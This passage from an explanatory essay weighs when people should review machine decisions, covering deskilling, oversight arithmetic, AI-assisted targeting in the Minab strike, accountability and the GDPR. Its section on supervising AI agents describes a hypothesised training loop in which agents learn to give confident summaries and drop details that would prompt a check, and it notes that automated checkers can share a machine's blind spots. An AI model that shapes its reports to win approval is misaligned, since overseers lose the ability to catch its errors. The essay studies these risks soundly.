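If people should keep creative work because they value it, that reason holds even if machines do the work better. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. The first version of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was 17 million lines long, so a computer could confirm that the hypothesis is true long before anyone could learn why from the proof. Hall and Myers raise the possibility that people also value some research questions partly because a person asked them.

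This reason applies more to some work than others. Someone waiting for a new drug cares whether it works, and is unlikely to accept a delay so that chemists can enjoy finding it. Someone reading a poem, however, may well care whether a person wrote it.

Sharing creative work with a machine needn't make it less enjoyable either. At Procter & Gamble, people who worked alone with AI reported a rise in enthusiasm, energy and excitement that was 0.46 standard deviations larger than that of people who worked alone without it. But the participants had signed up for a day of training in AI, and they might feel differently after a year of working with it. People also value work that isn't creative in the usual sense. Doctors with AI scribes, for example, reported that they could give their patients more attention.

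### Decisions inside the paperwork

The other half of the proposal assumes that administration involves no decisions that need a person. Licklider's own example casts doubt on this. To compare six experiments, he had to choose one definition of the speech-to-noise ratio. The calculations that followed were routine, but a different definition could have changed which results seemed to agree.

Coding a benefits claim can involve the same kind of choice. Suppose a claimant writes, "I help out in my brother's shop on Saturdays." A clerk has to record this as unpaid help or as employment, and recording it as employment may lead to a refusal. The official who formally decides the claim may see only the code. If a machine miscodes 1% of the agency's 10,000 claims, 100 decisions start from a wrong fact. A reviewer who would have caught some of these errors by reading the original letters cannot catch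 them from the codes alone. In Michigan, the step that turned an unanswered questionnaire into a finding of fraud was also nominally a matter of classification.

A medical note is similar. "No chest pain" and "did not mention chest pain" are different facts, and the next doctor may choose a treatment based on which one the note records. A doctor checking a scribe's draft can correct a mix-up between them only if they remember the conversation well enough to notice it. Writing the note also makes a doctor go over the case again, and some doctors may realise only then that they forgot to ask something. The scribe studies measured workload, burnout and time, so they wouldn't show whether doctors miss such things when they no longer write the note themselves.

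Routine work is also how many people learn their job. An official who has processed hundreds of ordinary payslips knows what an odd one looks like. The call workers in Allegheny County, who often disregarded a faulty risk score, had learned to assess reports before the score existed. Matt Beane (2019), in *Shadow Learning*, found that trainee surgeons got far less practice in robotic operations than in traditional ones, because a senior surgeon could control the robot without much help. This unintentionally removed work that trainees had learned from.

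AI can hide this problem by making beginners look competent. At Procter & Gamble, employees who rarely developed products did about as well alone with AI as teams that included someone with more experience. That is useful to the firm on the day, but the experiment didn't test whether they could do any better without AI afterwards. (Whether experts also lose skills they already have is a separate question.)

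Much paperwork has no such value, though. Nobody learns anything from copying an address into a third database, and a doctor typing notes at ten in the evening is probably not reflecting much on each patient. Having people do all of it for the sake of the few useful parts would waste the time Licklider wanted to save. A practical test is whether two competent people could reasonably make different entries and the difference could change what happens to someone. A machine can copy the claimant's address, which fails this test. The Saturdays in the shop pass it, so the agency should show the official the claimant's own words next to the code.

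Training doesn't require people to do all the routine work either. The agency could have each of ten trainees decide 200 ordinary claims by hand, then compare their answers with the machine's and have a senior official settle any disagreements. At 12 euros per claim, this would cost 24,000 euros, a fifth of the cost of having officials decide all 10,000. The actual cost would be higher because trainees are slower than experienced officials, but settling the disagreements would also reveal some of the machine's mistakes.

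## Does the case weaken as machines improve and people lose practice?

Officials who learned to decide claims by hand may later spend years checking a machine that makes fewer mistakes each year. They then have fewer errors to catch and more chances to overrule a correct recommendation, and with less practice they may lose the skill they need to tell which recommendations are wrong.

### The break-even for a better machine

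Suppose reviewers at the hypothetical benefits agency always catch 40% of the machine's errors, and every wrong decision still costs 1,000 euros. For 10,000 claims, these are the limits at which false overrides cancel out corrected errors.

| Machine's error rate | Wrong recommendations | Errors caught | Highest harmless false-override rate | Most that review can save per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
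| 5% | 500 | 200 | 2.1% | €20 |
| 1% | 100 | 40 | 0.4% | €4 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 4 | 0.04% | €0.40 |

With the 1% machine, an official who reads 50 files a day can overturn only one correct recommendation a week before review adds more errors than it removes. If reviewers overturned 3% of correct recommendations, they would correct 40 decisions and spoil 297. Even if they never spoiled one, review would be worthwhile only if it cost less than 4 euros a file, a third of what the agency pays for a fresh decision. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found that people usually made results worse when the machine was better than they were.

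The catch rate probably won't stay at 40%, because people miss more errors when errors are rare and developers are likely to fix the obvious ones first. At a catch rate of 20%, the limit for the 1% machine falls to 0.2%. But if reviewers still catch 40% and the remaining errors are five times as serious as a false override, the limit rises to 2%. The agency therefore needs to know how serious the remaining errors are as well as how many there are.

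### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft, explains why operators get worse at supervising automated systems. Bainbridge observed that designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave people the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator also has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

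Taking over from a machine requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. Someone who has only watched the controls for years may perform like a beginner. They will also take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

Knowledge of a process also depends on practice, because people learn how the process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on former manual operators, and that their successors would never acquire the same skills. Even a skilled operator needs to know what the process is doing now. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it, but a person who has to step in during an emergency doesn't have that time.

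Watching is no easier. According to Bainbridge, even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour if little happens on it. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Bainbridge's most serious objection is that an organisation installs a machine because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to judge those decisions. This is an "impossible task" if both have the same information. It is more feasible if the person has information the machine lacks, as the call workers in Allegheny County did. But they had learned the job before the score existed, so Bainbridge's worry about the next generation applies to their successors.

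The paper doesn't measure how quickly people lose these skills. Its practical conclusion is that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at work.

### What happened to chess teams

Chess has a long record of people working with machines that came to outplay them. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. A year later Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in the first match of "advanced chess", in which each player used a computer, according to the Internet Chess Club (2025). In the "freestyle" tournaments that followed, players could use any programs they liked.

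The best computer's rating passed the best person's in 2006, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*. Yet teams of people and computers, known as centaurs, generally did better than programs alone in the freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008. Arno Nickel, who directed a later tournament, explains in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* that the people prepared openings, decided which positions deserved longer analysis and compared programs that disagreed. They could therefore help without being better than the programs at finding moves.

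By 2014 the advantage was small at most. After 18 of that tournament's 29 rounds, teams had won 24 games against programs, lost 13 and drawn 59. If the two sides were equally strong, chance would produce a gap that wide about one time in ten. The teams had also played White, which moves first, more often than the programs, and some used several computers. Against a private program running on especially powerful hardware, the teams won four games, lost four and drew 22.

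Even the teams' earlier lead depended on the measure. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a newer program, Stockfish 4, to judge games from 2005 to 2008. Teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choice of move, but slightly less than half of the performances with the smallest average error.

Teams also dropped points because people made slips and lost time. In one 2014 game, Erdogan Günes missed a winning attack because several programs rated the position after the key move as a draw. In later tests on the same computer, Stockfish found the win in three minutes, while another program, Houdini, showed only a modest advantage after 100 minutes. Günes would have needed to know which program to trust, or to let the right one run for longer.

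Software has since also taken over the choice of which engine to follow, according to Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024). The post says that programs had been too strong for human help to make sense for years. The 2014 tournament seems to be the last large test of teams against programs, so nobody can say exactly when people stopped improving the results. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* describes people still researching openings with engines. But both opponents can use engines in correspondence chess, so the results don't show whether an engine would do better alone.

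People thus remained useful in chess for some time after machines could beat them, because they were doing a different task, and they lost that role once machines could do that task too. Most decisions about people suit machines less well than chess does. Chess has fixed rules, the whole position is on the board and every game has a clear result, whereas a benefits claim can depend on a fact that nobody put in the file.

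### Have doctors lost skill?

The best-known evidence that people get worse after working with AI comes from colonoscopy. A doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The AI switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after, excluding each centre's first 100 colonoscopies under the new arrangement. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

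Before they began using AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for patients' age and sex didn't remove the fall. Fortune (2025) reports that the result surprised Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, and that he suspects overreliance on AI was partly to blame.

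Lack of practice is an unlikely explanation, because the doctors still did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI and only a few months had passed. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had become less motivated and less focused when working without AI. A doctor used to seeing marks on the screen might search less actively when there are none, which would be more a change of habit than a loss of skill.

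AI may have caused only part of the fall, or none of it. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Doctors using AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%. Either the AI didn't fully make up for the doctors' decline, or something else lowered detection rates both with and without AI. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

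If the decline was real, it also affects how to read trials of AI. A trial run only in the second period would show AI raising the share of patients in whom adenomas were found by 2.9 percentage points, even though the doctors had found them in a larger share before they had AI.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting decline in how often doctors detected polyps after they stopped using AI (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, June 2026). The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

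| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's performance clearly changed after using AI. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the original odds, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. A lasting decline as large as the one in the Polish study (0.69) is therefore unlikely, although the two studies counted different types of growth.

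Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may disappear once doctors no longer expect help. But the Norwegian trial could have missed a loss of skill. The less experienced doctors may have improved anyway over the several years it lasted, and some of them did very few examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it.

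Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, also found no decline. They followed a Japanese centre for three years while half of its examination rooms had AI. In colonoscopies without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates improved, and the others stayed about the same. As the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* notes, the study covered a single centre, and its team included developers of the AI system.

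A February 2026 letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, draws a different warning from the Japanese data. Doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it, so the letter suggests that AI may distract them with trivial growths. That harm would come from using AI rather than from losing skill. But the study did not assign patients at random, so the gap could also reflect differences between the two groups of patients.

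In a broader 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. None of these colonoscopy studies tested doctors who had used AI for nearly every case for years, or who had never worked without it, which is the situation that worried Bainbridge most.

### Does overseeing AI agents make people worse at it?

Supervisors of AI agents may face both problems at once, because they do less of the work and have more to check. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than a person can read them. After many requests for permission, the person starts approving them without much thought. They also practise the underlying task less, so they become less able to recognise a bad plan even when they read it.

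Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make this worse. Suppose a tired user approves any plan with a confident summary. If the developer treats approvals as a sign of success and trains the next version on them, that version will produce more confident summaries and fewer details that might make someone stop and check. Later users will then find errors even harder to notice. The paper presents this loop as a possibility and doesn't measure it. The evidence for its other claims comes mostly from studies of other kinds of automation, short experiments and users' own accounts, so how fast supervisors of agents decline is still unknown.

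The paper proposes remedies for both problems. Supervisors would keep up their skills by regularly doing the task without AI and rotating between assisted and unassisted work. They would protect their attention by taking breaks, sharing long shifts and being asked to approve only actions that need human judgement. They would also record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. Employers would plant errors and give supervisors who miss them a break or more training.

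Some of these measures are more likely to work than others. Asking for fewer approvals reduces the load directly, while having people record their own view first helped in Green and Chen's experiment but not in the heart-sound trial. Bainbridge warned that adding artificial failures would make operators distrust the system. An employer could limit this by revealing the planted errors after each session, so that people don't blame the machine for them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking approval speed is also a form of workplace surveillance, and that staff may learn to satisfy the measure without checking more carefully.

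Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that people only have to judge a search engine's results, whereas they must authorise an agent's actions as part of a long plan, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. That may be too pessimistic, since participants in *Looks Fine to Me* supervised their coding agents better in the second round than in the first. But two rounds are too few to show how well people would supervise agents after a year of approving requests.

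### The argument for withdrawing people

If a machine is reliably better than the available reviewers, one response is to stop reviewing its decisions. Training reviewers to be slightly less harmful makes little sense when removing them would give better results at lower cost.

Machines can already do demanding work on their own. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the American military research agency, in which AI systems had to find and repair software flaws without human help. They found 54 of 63 planted flaws and produced acceptable repairs for 68% of those. The competition was a favourable case for machines because tests can often show whether a software repair works, and because planted flaws are of kinds that somebody already knows about.

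Withdrawing human reviewers is right only if the machine is better than they are on the cases it will receive, including unusual ones. The reviewers must also have no decisive information that the machine lacks, or the system must be able to recognise cases where they do and refer those to a person. Finally, there must be a way to detect any decline in the machine's performance without the reviewers.

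A second program might do that checking, but only if it doesn't miss the same errors. Ghanem proposes measuring this with a ratio:

(share of the first program's errors that the checker misses) ÷ (share of independently planted errors that it misses).

A ratio of 1 means that the two fail independently. Suppose the agency's 1% machine makes 100 errors, and a second program misses 20% of the errors that auditors plant. If the ratio is 1, the program also misses 20 of the machine's 100 errors. If it misses 60 of them, the ratio is 3. Programs trained on similar data may have a high ratio even if different companies built them. Ghanem points out that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view can also have a high ratio. If a second program has a lower ratio than the reviewers and misses few planted errors, the argument from different mistakes favours the program.

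### The argument for keeping people as insurance

Those who want to keep people reply that average accuracy is a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters, one of which could do more damage than all the machine's other mistakes together. This argument supports having people review every file only if they would recognise the disastrous mistake among thousands of good decisions. If they wouldn't, a payment limit or an automatic stop would protect the agency better.

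A new law can also suddenly make a machine's past accuracy figures irrelevant. Officials who understand the purpose of a benefit may be able to apply the new rules before anyone has tested the machine on them. This advantage depends on people adapting faster than the machine's developers can, which is plausible if the system was trained on years of past decisions, but less so if it is a language model that can read the new rules.

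A stand-by workforce is insurance against both problems. If *p* is the yearly chance of a failure, *L* the loss if nobody can take over, *s* the share of that loss that trained staff would prevent, and *K* the yearly cost of keeping them ready, the insurance is worth buying on average if

*p* × *s* × *L* > *K*.

Loss of skill lowers *s*, so an agency that keeps its staff but never lets them practise may be paying for very little. Staff also need time to act. Bainbridge advised automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap. Where a failure takes only seconds, the response must also be automatic, and if nobody can make that response reliable enough, Bainbridge thought the plant should not be built. A benefits agency usually has days or weeks to respond, so keeping staff as insurance makes more sense there.

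But people don't have to check every decision to be available in an emergency. Reading the machine's recommendations all day is also poor practice for deciding claims without them.

### What practice would cost

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand briefly in every shift, or train on a simulator if that was impractical. Suppose the agency handles 10,000 claims a year, and ten officials decide 50 each without the machine. At 12 euros per claim, these 500 decisions cost 6,000 euros. If officials are wrong 4% of the time and the machine 1%, letting the officials' decisions stand would also add about 15 mistakes, at a cost of 15,000 euros.

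The agency can avoid most of those mistakes by running the machine on the same claims and comparing the answers afterwards. If the errors are independent, the two sets of answers will differ on about 25 claims. Having a senior official settle these at 12 euros each brings the total cost to 6,300 euros. If the senior official is always right, this will also correct nearly all of the five errors the machine would have made on these claims, saving almost 5,000 euros and so offsetting most of the cost of practice.

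Fifty claims a year may be too few to keep a skill, and none of the studies above shows how many would be enough. At 200 claims per official, the cost before any savings would be 25,200 euros. Ordinary claims also don't prepare officials for unusual ones, so some of the practice should use difficult cases from the past. Bainbridge noted that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, but that trainers can teach general problem-solving with rare events the trainee hasn't met.

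Practice is cheap only if the officials have other useful work from which the agency can recall them. Keeping enough people on stand-by to decide all 10,000 claims would cost 120,000 euros a year. Suppose a failure would cost 600,000 euros, and officials who had kept in practice would prevent 80% of that loss. The full stand-by workforce would then be worth paying for only if failures happened more than once every four years. If the officials did other work and practised on 50 claims each, one failure every 76 years would be enough to justify the cost.

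## What reasons remain when the person does not make the decision more accurate?

Most of the nine roles that Crootof and colleagues list would remain even if the benefits agency's machine made fewer mistakes than its officials. Claimants may want a person to judge them, somebody may have to answer for a refusal, and an official may be able to stop a policy that a program would carry out. Reasons like these can justify some loss of accuracy, but only if the person can do what the reason requires.

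### Dignity

*AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2024) argues that judging people takes emotion and moral judgement as well as facts. A program can estimate the chance that a convicted person will reoffend, but it can't settle how much that chance should count towards the sentence, because that depends on what punishment is for. Algorithms also favour what is easy to measure, so they may use a record of what somebody did but not why they did it.

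The part of this argument that concerns the quality of decisions has lost some force now that language models can read a claimant's letter. But even if the outcome were the same, people may deserve to be judged by someone who can understand their situation. Suppose a claimant missed a deadline because her son was dying. A program with a rule about bereavement can excuse the delay, but nobody at the agency will have understood what happened to her.

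Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, doubts that human judgement shows people more respect than a machine's decision does. An official in a busy system may judge a claimant in minutes, expose her failings or dislike her, whereas a machine is impersonal. Users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. Huq also suspects that the wish for a human decision-maker is partly a habit that the next generation may not share. The law professor Cary Coglianese largely agrees in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, and points out that some people now wait years for a human decision.

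Equal treatment is a form of respect too, and human discretion can undermine it. In 2005 the US Supreme Court freed federal judges from binding sentencing guidelines. Huq cites a study which found that differences between judges then doubled, so a defendant assigned a harsh judge could get six months more. Solove and Matsumi see some value in inconsistency, because it leaves room for exceptions and prevents one bias from affecting everybody, but those benefits do little for the defendant with the harsh judge.

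Huq tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead, meaning a decision from a tool that uses sound data, meets professional standards and respects due process, privacy and equality. Better tools would also protect people who never complain. But this right would not help the bereaved claimant, who isn't complaining that the decision was wrong. Huq's examples of hurried and hostile officials support better hearings as much as they support machines. Some claimants want a listener and others want privacy, so letting them choose would respect both.

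The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Huq also thinks machines are unsuited to decisions with a moral component. Solove and Matsumi quote him on this.

### Accountability

A machine can't be fired or imprisoned, so people want a human to answer for what it does. The blame often falls on the person nearest the machine. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame for a technology they had limited control over, which protects the technology rather than a person.

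One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447. In 2009 ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. The controls didn't let either pilot feel what the other was doing, so at one point one pushed forward while the other pulled back. The stall warning stopped when the aircraft's angle became extreme, then sounded again whenever they correctly lowered the nose. All 228 people on board died. Airbus had known about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this aircraft. American news reports nonetheless concentrated on the pilots. The autopilot had worked as its certification required, so officially only the pilots could have failed.

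Operators do make real mistakes. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off while Uber's software was driving. But police said the safety driver had been streaming a television show. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Elish objects to explanations that leave out the designers and managers who made the operator's mistake likely, but she doesn't claim that operators are innocent.

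Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians couldn't have known of the fault, and the accidents became public only after months of investigation. Elish therefore expects operators to become moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents.

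An official who signs a machine's decisions is in a similar position. In Catalonia, staff use a program called RisCanvi to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending. They agree with it 96.8% of the time, according to research cited in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, although only 18% of its positive predictions are correct. A system's designers can also steer the person formally in charge. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (2023) analyses how far an algorithm's recommendations alone can influence a judge who keeps the final say and the responsibility.

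It is fairer to hold people responsible for what they could control. A benefits official can answer for ignoring a letter they had time to read. If they had no time, the manager who set the quota of files should answer, and the director who bought the machine should answer for its known faults. The agency has to name these people in advance and record what they knew, but it doesn't need a person in every decision.

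### The strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and other counts are higher. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that the school was next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall was built between 2013 and 2016. People briefed on the American inquiry said the coordinates came from outdated intelligence that did not show the school. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

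American forces were using Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir that reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude. Accounts conflict over Maven's part in the strike. Bloomberg's sources in the inquiry blamed outdated intelligence, tight deadlines and heavy reliance on AI, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. But former military officials and others told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that the base was probably on a list people compiled over decades. They thought AI might have spotted the school.

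The head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said people kept the final authority over what to attack. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying intelligence and that there is no evidence its software caused the error, according to Fakti.bg's *US used AI in Minab school strike that killed 175*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026).

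All of these statements could be true, and they would still not answer what more than 120 members of Congress asked in March: did a person verify the target? A human final decision establishes who had the authority to approve the strike. It doesn't establish that this person could have known about the school. According to Bloomberg's sources, an analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. Someone who saw only that database would have had little reason for doubt. Time may also have been short, because American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. (Many people worked in parallel, and they may have reviewed some targets beforehand.)

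The person who approved the strike would become a moral crumple zone if they took all the blame. Blaming only the software would excuse whoever failed to update the database and whoever set the pace. Outsiders can't divide the responsibility without a published inquiry, so keeping a human in the loop has not yet produced much accountability in this case.

### Acceptance

People may refuse to use a machine that nobody can correct. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested this with 292 students, who predicted other people's maths test results from short profiles. The students could take advice from a statistical model or a person. The advice was almost identical, and the students knew both sources were equally accurate on average. When they had to accept the advice unchanged, they chose the model 66% of the time. When they could adjust it, they chose the model 7 percentage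 points more often. They also felt more confident in their predictions, as the researchers report in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*.

The students' adjustments made the predictions less accurate. The students were less likely to change advice that was far off than advice that was nearly right, and they tended to make smaller changes to the worst advice.

A reviewer who makes the machine's decisions less accurate can still reduce total errors if enough people then accept the machine instead of a worse alternative. In an earlier example, the benefits agency's officials got 8% of claims wrong alone and 6% with the machine's advice, while the machine alone got 5% wrong. Suppose claimants may refuse the machine and have an official decide unaided. If 66% accept the machine without a reviewer and 73% accept it with one, the agency makes about 602 errors in 10,000 claims without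 reviewers and 654 with them. Reviewers would reduce errors only if they raised acceptance above 99%.

Acceptance is a poor reason for human review if it depends on the false belief that reviewers make decisions more accurate. An agency that knows its reviewers add mistakes would be misleading claimants, who might then see less need to check or appeal against a refusal. Their trust could also collapse once they learned about the added mistakes.

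The agency could publish both error rates and see whether claimants still prefer a reviewed decision. Some might, because they value being able to talk to somebody. That preference should count when people give up accuracy in their own case. But when an official wrongly adjusts a recommendation, a claimant bears the consequences, unlike in the study, where the students made only their own predictions worse.

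### Friction and refusal

Automation lets a state use its powers with less labour, so requiring human involvement can limit how much it uses them. Huq accepts that there might be a duty to keep people involved in operating armed drones if this limited the use of lethal force without seriously harming the war effort. Having officials do paperwork can have a similar effect. Michigan's MIDAS system made 40,000 or more fraud findings without human involvement. If an official had spent half an hour on each, the work would have taken at least 20,000 hours, and the state would have had to consider whether so many accusations were worth that time.

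Delay also holds up good decisions, such as payments to people who need them. A daily limit on fraud findings, for example, can slow a machine without involving a person. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary on the war in Iran, criticises the lack of a rule that would require a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave harm to civilians. Such a rule wouldn't depend on someone staying alert while approving strikes quickly.

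But unlike a daily limit, officials can object to a policy. They can resign, refuse to sign, or warn their superiors, as Michigan's staff did, so a harmful policy is harder to carry out if it depends on many officials.

But an official's values may be worse than those of the people who chose the system. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that recommends which job seekers should get training. A government might want the program to reduce unemployment and to treat different groups fairly. Caseworkers who make the final decisions could undermine fairness through prejudice, or because nobody has told them it is one of the aims.

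Tschiatschek and colleagues illustrated this with a standard dataset on house prices in 506 areas of Boston. Their model predicted whether an area's house prices were high or low, and they penalized it if its predictions depended on the area's share of black residents or its property tax rate. The sizes of the penalties represented the government's values. A wide range of penalties led to the same decisions in at least 99% of cases, so a person who could change only 1% of decisions could in effect replace the government's values with others.

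No real officials took part, and one could conclude that values which differ in only 1% of decisions hardly differ in practice. But regardless of the data, whoever can change the decisions can change the aims they serve. That is undemocratic if a caseworker quietly disregards a lawful policy, but it could have protected people from Robodebt, which was unlawful. An official who refuses openly and gives reasons lets a superior or a court settle the matter. Friction is therefore a better reason for a protected right to refuse and report than for an unrestricted power to override.

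### When an appeal is enough

*The right to human decision* distinguishes three possible rights: to contest a machine's decision before a person, to opt out and have a person decide, and to exclude machines from certain decisions. The reason for involving a person determines which of these rights, if any, is needed.

| Reason | Does every decision need a person? | What else could meet it? |
|---|---|---|
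| Dignity | Yes, where the decision is itself a moral judgement, such as a criminal sentence | A choice between person and machine, or a hearing on appeal |
| Accountability | Only where a mistake would be grave and irreversible | Named people who answer for the system |
| Acceptance | No | Published error rates and a right to opt out |
| Friction | Only where speed is itself a danger, as in the use of force | Limits and automatic pauses |
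| Refusal | No, but some staff must see what the system does | Protection for staff who refuse or report |
| Contestability | Only where nobody could undo the harm | An appeal to a person |

Appeals can also correct errors at a lower cost than reviewing every file. Suppose the agency's machine refuses 4,000 of the 10,000 claims, 300 of them wrongly. If 40% of the wrongly refused claimants appeal and 10% of the others do, officials hear 490 appeals, of which 120 should succeed. That is 24% of appeals, although only 7.5% of refusals are wrong, because claimants know things about their own cases that help them judge whether to appeal. If officials allow 90% of the justified appeals and 4% of the rest, they correct 108 decisions and wrongly reverse 15. At 60 euros per appeal, the hearings cost 29,400 euros and save 93,000.

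Huq objects that wealth, education and social class may determine who appeals, and that officials can't easily tell honest claimants from dishonest ones. In this example, officials could wrongly allow up to 29% of the bad appeals before they added more errors than they removed. The first objection is harder to answer because 180 wrongly refused claimants never appeal, and the agency would have to audit a random sample of refusals to find them.

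Huq considers, but doubts, the option of saving money by hearing appeals only from people close to the machine's cut-off. This would shut out some of the clearest errors. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her, an error that one conscientious person eventually discovered. False information like this can put somebody far beyond the cut-off.

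An appeal to a person can also become a formality. *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (AUSPUBLAW, 2025) reports that Nevada planned to have a program draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and evidence. This would cut the work from three hours to five minutes, and a human referee would review and sign each ruling. A referee who had heard the claimant might notice in five minutes that the draft left something out, but one who hadn't would have to rely largely on the program's account.

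## What does the law require of the person in the loop?

Most laws that require a person in the loop give that person the power to change the decision, but hardly any require evidence that people use this power well.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly serious way. Refusing a benefits claim would count, and the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The article allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person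 obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The idea of requiring human involvement goes back to a French law of 1978 that banned automated court decisions, according to *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025). In 1992 the European Commission defended the GDPR's predecessor by saying that "human judgment must have its place", which is closer to an argument about dignity than one about accuracy. Organisations can comply easily. In an example from *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), an insurer that uses an automated system to set contract terms satisfies the law by offering a phone line where customers can ask a person to reconsider.

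The Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

### When a score is the decision

A lender refused a loan to a German woman, whom the court papers call OQ, after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. SCHUFA gave her her score and explained roughly how it calculated scores, but it kept the factors and their weights secret and said its clients made the actual decisions.

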